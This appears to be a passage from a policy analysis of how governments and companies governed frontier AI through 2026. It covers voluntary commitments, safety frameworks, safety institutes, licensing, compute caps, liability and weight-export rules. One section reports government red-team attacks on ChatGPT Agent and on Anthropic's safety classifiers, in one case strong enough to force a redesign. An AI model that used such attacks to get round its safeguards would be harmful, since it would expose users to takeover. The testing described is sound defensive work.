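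In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments, which they broke into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in documents that each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every case independently, agreed on about three quarters, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

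The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. Companies scored 92 per cent on marking AI-generated content, partly because half of them made no image or audio models and so passed automatically.

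The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results, but only the lower figure fits their other numbers. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could be at most 21 per cent.

The scores measure disclosure. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and companies can have good reason to keep security details private. Some of the companies also do little model development and have few weights to protect. The scores don't show whether a company changed anything because of its promise, since several of the practices, such as reporting what a model can do, are also good marketing. The result that bears directly on testing is that only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing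 information with the government, based on their August 2024 agreements with the US institute. More than a year after the first promises, the other 14 of the 16 companies had published nothing that met the standard.

Companies made a second major set of promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish safety frameworks. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Taken literally, this rule is stricter than most governments have considered, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, eight had not published a framework by late 2025,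 including all three Chinese signatories.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. No company scored as high as 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", and some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

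The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues used criteria against which a young industry was bound to score badly. They worked at SaferAI and took the criteria from the organisation's own proposed scheme for managing AI risk, which borrows from aviation and nuclear power. Their comparison between companies is harder to dismiss. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Vague wording becomes a legal problem once a law such as SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to do something it only said it may consider.

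### Setting the dates side by side

A study cannot have caused a decision made before it was available, so the table lists what each government or company adopted and which of the seven studies from 2023 and 2024 were available at the time.

| Date | Adopted | Studies already available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | First White House commitments | None |
| 26 October to 2 November 2023 | British and American institutes | The three British papers, from the same few days |
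| 14 February 2024 | Japanese institute | The British papers |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments, network, Singapore's institute | Also the Gladstone plan and Bengio's interim report |
| August 2024 | US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Also NTIA's report on open weights |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | Canadian, South Korean, Indian and French institutes | All seven |
| May 2026 | US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | All seven |

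The Gladstone plan came too late to have caused anything in the first three rows. Its authors' earlier briefings could have contributed, though officials had tended to tell them that another department was responsible.

The British papers are a less clear case. Sunak announced the institute the same week his government published them, and the institute's founding document cites the discussion paper for its account of the risks. But the same government produced all of these documents for the same summit, and the organisation that became the institute had already been hiring researchers for months. The papers and the institute more likely both came from a decision earlier in 2023 to make AI safety a British priority.

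The studies came early enough to have influenced the measures in the later rows, but the dates don't show that they did. When NIST announced the 2024 agreements, it said they built on the executive order and the White House commitments. In 2026 it credited the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It mentioned no commissioned study either time. An agency might leave out a report as contentious as Gladstone's for political reasons, so the omission isn't conclusive. But evaluating advanced models had been part of the US institute's purpose since November 2023, and signing agreements to get access to them was the obvious next step.

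The Seoul commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Bengio's interim report is an unlikely source for the commitments, because it came out the same month and contained no recommendations.

### Taskforces, summits and imitation

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the institute, keeping the same purpose throughout, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had published an essay in April warning of a race to build "God-like AI". The same month Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain early or priority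 access to their models. The government therefore had the chair, the staff and the promise of access before it published its papers. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government described the new body as a way of putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing".

Summits gave governments a deadline for creating institutes. At Bletchley, 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. All of the eight national institutes except Japan's were launched or announced near a major international meeting: Britain's and the United States' around Bletchley, Singapore's around Seoul, Canada's and South Korea's within two weeks of the network's San Francisco meeting, and India's and France's within two weeks of the Paris summit in February 2025.

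This pattern could be misleading, because a minister with an institute ready to launch will naturally wait for a summit to announce it. Canada, for example, had announced the funding for its institute seven months before the launch. So summits may explain when governments announced these institutes better than why they wanted them. But it is also awkward for a government to arrive at a summit with nothing to announce, and it can create an institute without passing a law.

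Governments also copied each other. The United States announced its institute six days after Britain announced one with almost the same name, and promised in the announcement to work with it. Singapore agreed to partner with the British institute when it launched, and had its own six months later. The repeated name is evidence of copying, because governments reacting separately to ChatGPT could have arrived at the same idea but would not have chosen the same name so often. The institutes differed more in organisation than in name. Singapore gave the title to a university centre, and France coordinated bodies it already had.

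In one case, the institute influenced the study. The British institute was operating before Bengio's report existed, and it housed the staff who helped him produce it.

### Three ways of using a study

Research can influence a government without causing any particular decision. Policy scholars often distinguish three uses of research. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* traces this typology to the American sociologist Carol Weiss and later scholars who extended it. In instrumental use, officials apply a finding directly to a decision. In conceptual use, research changes how they think about a subject, which may later change policy. In symbolic use, they cite research to justify a position they already held.

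Weiss did not expect much instrumental use. In a 1979 article, she called it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned research to settle decisions directly, according to AcaWiki's summary, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. A study can do so only if it reaches people with the authority to decide while they are deciding, and if its findings are clear and do not offend strong political interests. She was writing about social science, but the Gladstone plan fell short on three of these conditions. The bureau that received it could not create a regulator, its central claims were about future systems that nobody could yet test, and its proposals would have restricted some of the country's most valuable companies.

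The UK AI Safety Institute's choice of what to test is one good example of instrumental use, on a smaller scale. By its own account, the institute started from the three areas of risk in the government's October 2023 discussion paper, narrowed them after talking to industry and academics, and added tests of safeguards. This fits Weiss's finding that when studies affected decisions directly, the decisions were usually narrow and low-level.

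The founding document's citation of the same paper looks more like symbolic use, because Sunak had already announced the institute, but it is hard to be sure. *Looking both ways*, a review of how researchers measure influence on policy, points out that officials may not admit to using research symbolically, or may not realise that they are.

Conceptual use of all seven studies is plausible but difficult to establish. Officials in many countries now talk about loss of control, marginal risk and uplift. The studies helped to spread those terms but did not invent them, and the same officials also heard them from companies, campaigners and advisers. Good evidence would be a record of an official who changed their view after reading a study and then acted differently. Published documents rarely include this, so the case for conceptual use rests mostly on its being likely.

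### Did the tests change anything?

Critics sometimes call the institutes themselves symbolic, meaning that they let a government appear to act while companies carry on as before. This criticism is separate from the claim that governments used research symbolically. An institute could be useful even if no study influenced its creation, and its usefulness can be judged by what its tests changed.

Voluntary testing led to changes in some products. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. It found two previously unknown flaws that could, in certain circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute's work on biological safeguards that summer led to more than a dozen detailed reports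 of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by further training its monitoring systems. By the end, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger.

Anthropic described a similar experience in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government teams tested its classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, before and after Anthropic released the models those classifiers protected. One of their attacks worked so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only the flaw it exposed. The British institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director, Beaumont (2025).

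Most of this evidence comes from the companies and institutes involved, which all benefit from saying that the partnership works. NIST, for instance, supports its statement that CAISI's research led to concrete improvements by citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's own blog posts. But the charge that the institutes do nothing is wrong, because both companies described specific faults in products they were selling, which a company seeking only good publicity would have had reason to leave out.

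A narrower version of the charge still holds. Every fix in these accounts was one the developer wanted to make. A company does not want attackers to take over its customers' computers, and the government specialists help it for free. No institute in these accounts asked a developer to hold back a model it was ready to sell, so the accounts don't show what a developer would do if the advice were expensive to follow.

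## What became of licensing, compute caps, liability and weight controls?

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a licensing law for frontier models, and no legislature appears to have considered a bill to cap the computation used to train them. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule requiring export licences for some model weights, but the Trump administration dropped it four months later, before companies had to comply. The European Union abandoned a proposed liability law written specially for AI but kept a broader one that covers defective software.

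### The licence OpenAI asked for

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing AI development at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. He wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. At least four senators, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, the law firm Pillsbury reported. Reactions outside Congress ranged from applause to disdain, according to BigDATAwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023).

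Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" (press report republished by techyes).

Four months later Hawley backed licensing anyway. On 8 September 2023 he and the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, published a framework for legislation. The framework, summarised in Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent body, give it information about their models and submit to audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, it would also let people sue AI companies for breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms, as Hawley had wanted, and would stop the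 companies from using Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework "a strong and positive step". The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group that wanted licences for models like GPT-4, quoted him with approval in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). But the framework was an outline, not a bill, and researchers at Georgetown University's CSET pointed out that lawmakers would have to define key elements before they could license developers properly. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. A year after the announcement, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) still listed the framework as a proposal.

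The two senators introduced a different proposal in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. By comparison, California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation.

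This comes close to licensing, but a developer could comply with the bill by joining the programme and answering its requests. The bill does not make release depend on the test results or expressly empower the energy secretary to refuse it. It mentions licensing only as a subject for study. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including any licensing requirements that the test data supported. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee.

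By then Altman had turned against approval before release. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before launch would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. In June 2026 he asked Congress to give the Commerce Department more money and specialists for testing, and to reject mandatory approval. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* described this as consistent with OpenAI's earlier positions. It matches his 2025 testimony but contradicts his 2023 proposal for an agency that could stop a developer by withdrawing its licence.

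The idea of a government veto returned in September 2026, when senators negotiating a federal AI bill wanted to let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. If the government had to step in to stop a release, the veto would differ from a licence because developers could release models without waiting for approval. In practice, the difference might be small if officials examined every important model.

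The United States had no federal licensing requirement for AI as of August 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

### Would a licence work?

The best reason to want licensing is competition between companies. *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* (Wasil, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that needs two years to learn how to control its new system and fears that a rival is two months behind. Its own safety policy requires it to stop, but it will be tempted to break the policy because stopping alone would give up its lead and may not make anyone safer. A licensing requirement would make both companies wait, although a national one would not make a foreign rival wait. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an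 IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that governments already require advance approval for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

One objection to licensing is that it would benefit established companies, because the cost of applying does not shrink in proportion to the applicant's size. If an application cost $10 million, it would add 1 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run and 50 per cent to the cost of a $20 million one. Large companies also have the money to spend years influencing the agency, which is the kind of capture Hawley worried about.

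Belfield replies that only the largest training runs should need a licence. Only five to ten companies in the world can carry them out, each once or twice a year, and compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they already spend. But smaller developers would stay exempt only if the threshold kept rising. A threshold fixed at the level of GPT-4, which the Center for AI Policy supported, would cover more and smaller companies each year as that level became cheaper to reach. Raising the threshold, however, would exempt models that the agency had previously considered worth licensing. Congress would have to choose between protecting small developers and regulating a fixed level of danger.

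The lack of reliable tests is a harder problem. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) favour a treaty with strict oversight but describe evaluation as an immature science. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. They also report an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous, because making a weapon takes more than answers. With tests like these, a licensing office could confidently approve weak models but would have little basis for judging the strong models that licensing is meant to control.

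Supporters of strict rules answer that the developer should have to prove safety. Miotti and Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, want companies to provide affirmative evidence of safety before they may proceed. Under this rule the developer loses when evidence is missing, but the rule does not produce the evidence. If nobody can show that a frontier model is safe, the licensing office must either refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, or approve some on weak grounds.

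Two other replies are more practical. Righetti recommends deciding what evidence would persuade policymakers and the public, and designing tests to produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with a model's help. An office could also base licences on things inspectors already know how to check, such as security. Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which a developer at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff from stealing its weights. In 2024 no company had reached that level. A licence that required it would not have depended on any test of what a model can do, but on that evidence it would have stopped all the leading developers until they improved their security.

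Developers of open models have a separate complaint, that an agency could in effect ban open release by requiring them to monitor users or be able to withdraw a model. Revoking a licence, as the agency Altman proposed could have done, achieves little once thousands of people have copies of the model. The 2025 bill expressly counts publishing an open-source system as deployment, but its conditions concern testing and would be easier to meet than a monitoring or withdrawal requirement.

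Belfield expected that no university, start-up or volunteer group could pay for a frontier training run, which answers part of this complaint. His point does not cover Meta, which published a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For companies of that size, an agency could permit open release when the weights add little to existing dangers, the standard that Commerce Department staff applied in 2024, but applying it would again require reliable tests. The objection about established companies is manageable if the threshold is high enough, but no threshold can make up for the lack of reliable tests.

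### Compute caps never reached a legislature

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter set no limit in FLOP, but later proposals did.

Scholefield and colleagues compared several of these proposals. Miotti and Wasil would start regulating at 10^21 FLOP, a group led by Robert Trager at 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. Tolga Bilge drafted a treaty that would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just under that upper limit, so only the joint laboratory, not OpenAI, could have trained it under the treaty.

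PauseAI's line is ten thousand times higher than the 10^21 line, which is half the figure Belfield gives for GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Much of the difference arises because some proposals set the line where oversight would begin, and others set it where training would be forbidden. But the gap also suggests that supporters of limits did not agree on how much computation is dangerous. A legislator who wanted to introduce a cap in 2023 had no accepted number to put in the bill.

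A compute cap has one clear advantage over a licence, which is that nobody has to judge whether a finished model is safe, so the lack of reliable tests matters much less. Officials would need to know only who has large numbers of advanced chips and what they are doing with them. Belfield argued that this would be easier than tracking nuclear technology. Each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. Wasil considered a global cap the most robust way to limit dangerous development while keeping the benefits of existing systems.

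A compute cap forbids useful models along with dangerous ones. A country that adopted one alone would also hold back its own companies while companies elsewhere continued. Even a worldwide cap would weaken every year, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation.

The rate of about one halving a year, which the British government cited in 2023, shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that governments had agreed on a cap of C operations that year. After t years, a developer staying within the cap could build a model that would originally have taken

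C × 2^t

operations. With a cap of 10^24, the developer could match GPT-4 legally once 2^t reached 21, which takes about 4.4 years. A cap adopted when GPT-4 appeared would therefore permit its equal in the second half of 2027.

To prevent this, governments would have to halve the cap every year. After five years the limit would be about 3 × 10^22, one thirty-second of the original. The cap would also become harder to police each year, even if nobody bought another chip, because it would cover runs that need fewer chips. At full speed, a run of 10^24 needs about 5,300 A100 chips for a week, and so a large data centre. A run of 3 × 10^22 needs about 160 chips for a week, which a great many companies and universities have.

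The people who proposed limits knew about this problem. Miotti and Wasil wanted the treaty's members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the figure, and Heim and Koessler thought regulators might need to revise a threshold every couple of months. A review is much easier to agree on for a threshold than for a cap, because thresholds usually have to rise while caps have to fall. As companies use more computation, a government can raise a reporting threshold so that it still applies only to the largest models, which Belfield says was the intention, and the companies that drop below it are pleased. A government that lowers a cap forbids something it allowed the year before, possibly after companies have paid for the data centres.

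Mistakes also do less harm with a threshold than with a cap. If a harmless model crosses the European Union's threshold of 10^25, its developer has to do some unnecessary evaluation and paperwork. If a dangerous model stays below it, the EU can still designate the model for the stricter duties, as CSIS noted. A cap set at the wrong level would block a useful model or let a dangerous one through. Legislators could therefore adopt 10^25 or 10^26 as a trigger without being sure that the number was right. It is hard to know whether they reasoned this way, because they appear never to have debated a cap and left no record of rejecting one.

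Congress could still make a threshold difficult to correct. Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act let officials revise their thresholds. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to enact a resolution approving it before it took effect. If the computation needed for a given capability halves each year, a two-year delay in Congress would let a developer just below the threshold build what once took four times as much computation.

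### Europe dropped one liability law and kept another

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have made it easier for injured people to show that someone was at fault, but they would still have had to show it, as the directive did not impose strict liability. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. In some cases the court could also have presumed that the company's fault caused what the system did, unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

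The European liability law that survived is stricter in one respect than the directive that was withdrawn. In 2024 the EU revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI systems. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses, so someone wrongly refused a loan by a faulty system must rely on other national or European laws. The withdrawn directive would have helped with some of those claims.

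### American liability bills

Hawley returned to his preference for lawsuits in September 2025, when he and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would treat AI systems as products. In his office's press release, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared them to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker.

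Under the bill, developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A deployer, meaning a company that uses someone else's system, could be liable for misusing or modifying it. The deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer could be sued and had the money to pay. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* points out that the bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. This would help people who have already been harmed, but it cannot change how carefully developers acted before the law passed.

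More proposals followed in 2026:

- In March Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, circulated a draft called the Trump America AI Act. Developers and deployers would owe a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- In September the senators negotiating a federal bill discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) attributed this to a Senate aide and a lobbyist.
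- At a hearing on 30 September Hawley called for liability when AI agents attack computer systems. The position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). By the next day he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill making both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported.
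- On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic AI risks the same day, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* noted.

The liability proposals have sponsors from both parties. The later ones also focus more on agents, which can harm people who have never used them. Customers may give up some rights when they accept a developer's terms of service, but if someone else's agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital has not agreed to any terms, and current law may not make clear whom it can sue.

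### Can lawsuits replace a regulator?

Under liability, officials do not have to know in advance which precautions a developer should take. The developer usually knows more about its own model than an agency does, and having to pay for harm gives it a reason to find and use the cheapest effective safeguard. Liability also avoids much of the testing problem, because courts examine injuries that have happened instead of predicting them.

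The reasoning fails for very large disasters because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. If a $500 million safeguard would remove the danger, the company would save money by refusing to buy it, even though society would benefit from the purchase. Compulsory insurance would reduce the gap if any insurer would cover the full amount. Otherwise the government needs a way to act before the disaster, such as the licences that the Gladstone plan combined with liability.

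Liability is hard to prove even for ordinary accidents. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg doubted that traditional product law fits AI well. A court would have to decide whether the system was defective when the company sold it, though the system may have changed since, and whether the defect caused the harm. Other critics of the AI LEAD Act said that its standards were too vague to guide developers, or that it would hold back innovation. Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove the defect and the causal link. The withdrawn European directive would have addressed these problems more directly, by giving claimants access to the company's evidence and sometimes presuming the causal link.

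Liability therefore works reasonably well for faulty products but poorly for catastrophes, so it is a weak substitute for the licences and caps proposed in 2023, most of which were meant to prevent catastrophes.

### The rule on exporting model weights

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a few days before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and controlled the sale of advanced chips and the export of model weights. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the top tier contained 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The bottom tier contained China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Almost all other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen, were in the middle tier.

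The rule's weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company needed a licence to export the weights or transfer them within a foreign country. An American developer with a general authorisation from the Commerce Department could send them to data centres in Canada without a separate licence, but would need one for data centres in India. It could apply for a licence to send them to China, but officials would start by presuming that they should refuse.

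A company had to meet 19 requirements to get the general authorisation. The strictest concerned protecting model weights from theft. For example, the company had to limit how fast anyone could copy data out of its systems and restrict how users could interact with the model. It also had to notify the government when it trained an advanced model. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. Offering easier exports to companies that complied let the government regulate the security of model weights without a new law from Congress.

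The rule also capped computing power, but per country rather than per training run. Each middle-tier country could import up to the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, worth about $1.25 billion, or more if its companies or foreign ones obtained special authorisations. Small orders did not count towards the cap. CSIS described the aim as keeping these countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule placed at 10^26 FLOP.

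The quota would have discouraged frontier training but was too large to rule it out. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that speed in training. At that rate, the full quota could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, though a country would have needed to put nearly all its chips in one place to do it.

The argument for controls on weights is good, because a government that restricts chips gains little if a rival can steal a finished model from a badly protected data centre in a third country.

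However, the rule exempted open weights. A company that needed a licence to send its model to one customer in India could publish the same model worldwide without one. American export controls generally do not apply to published information. The gap may have mattered little to the leading closed developers, which had strong commercial reasons not to publish in early 2025. CSIS worried more that middle-tier governments could escape the controls by turning to open models, to which Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were leading contributors. It also expected resentment from allies left out of the top tier, such as Poland and the Baltic states.

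On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries in the second tier. Those complaints were mainly about the chip quotas and the ranking of countries, so they are weak evidence that the Trump administration objected to protecting weights, which the rule also covered. CSIS reported that in June 2026 the government used export controls again, to keep people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models.

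### Outcomes by December 2026

The table marks American bills as pending if Congress can still pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

| Measure | Outcome | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US licence for frontier models | Proposed and failed | The framework of 2023 did not lead to a licensing law |
| US mandatory testing before release | Proposed, pending | Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 |
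| Cap on computation for training | Never proposed in law | Open letter, treaty drafts and the Gladstone plan |
| Compute threshold for duties | In force | EU AI Act and California's SB 53 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposed and failed | The Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
| EU strict liability for defective software | In force | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| US federal liability for AI developers | Proposed, pending | AI LEAD Act of 2025 and the Hawley–Murphy bill of 2026 |
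| US export licences for closed weights | Enacted and withdrawn | Issued January 2025, dropped May 2025 |
| US conditions on publishing weights | Proposed, pending | Only through the testing bill of 2025 |

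## Were the adopted measures simply the cheap ones?

Most of the adopted measures were cheap, but cost only partly explains why governments chose them. Licensing would have taken little public money, though it would have cost developers more, mainly through delay. In the United States it also needed an act of Congress, which takes effort and can fail, whereas a president could found an institute or demand reports under existing law. The need for a statute helps explain which measures came first, but not why Britain, where governments can usually pass the bills they want, also stopped at an institute.

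### Public money

Britain spends far more on its institute than the United States or Canada does. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

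ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The government had recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asked for $16 million on top of a base of $11 million, with 34 new posts. It expected CAISI to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. By August 2026 Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing these evaluations.

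| Body | Money | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, about $88 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| US CAISI | $10 million for 2026, $27 million requested for 2027 | 34 new posts requested for 2027 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024, and C$50 million more in the 2026 strategy | A government office, with research done largely through other bodies |
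| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $971 million for 2026, $892 million requested for 2027 | About 2,800 full-time posts in 2026, 2,606 requested for 2027 |

The Canadian figures come from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) and Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. The last row comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). The commission licenses reactors and radioactive materials, and in 2026 it had almost a hundred times CAISI's budget. That looks like strong evidence that governments adopted the measures they did because they were cheap.

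But the comparison exaggerates what an AI licence would cost the public. The commission oversees more than 90 power reactors, which it inspects for decades, and thousands of users of radioactive material, and it charges them fees. The previous year's *Congressional Budget Justification* projected that fees would cover $819 million of the commission's $971 million budget, leaving taxpayers about $152 million.

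A licensing office for frontier models would have far less to review, between 5 and 20 training runs a year on Belfield's figures. If the office cost as much as the British institute, $88 million, and charged all of it to applicants, the fee would be about $4 million to $18 million per run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of individual training programmes in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects one to three billion per model by late 2027. The fee would add about 1 to 4 per cent to the cost of a $500 million programme.

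The estimate is rough, since a licensing office would need lawyers and inspectors and, unlike the British institute, couldn't choose which models to examine. But it would have to be too low by a factor of ten before the cost to the government became a serious obstacle.

The United States also spent little on the option it preferred. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. For 2026 Congress had put $663 million into special projects through NIST's budget, 66 times CAISI's allocation. Congress could therefore have afforded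 a bigger institute, or a licensing office, if enough members had wanted one.

### The cost to developers

Few published estimates exist of what frontier AI rules would cost developers, and the better-known figures are for other rules. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes official estimates for California's proposed privacy rules. The state's economists expected a risk assessment to take each business 120 hours in the first year, at an average of $56.40 an hour. That is $6,768 per business, or about $354 million if all 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law had to do one.

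Frontier rules, by contrast, would apply to only a few developers. Ten developers would each have to spend $35 million in a year to match that total. A rule can therefore demand a lot from each of them and still cost the economy less than routine paperwork for thousands of firms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that if developers had to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use, the higher compliance cost would fall on a few developers with the resources to bear it.

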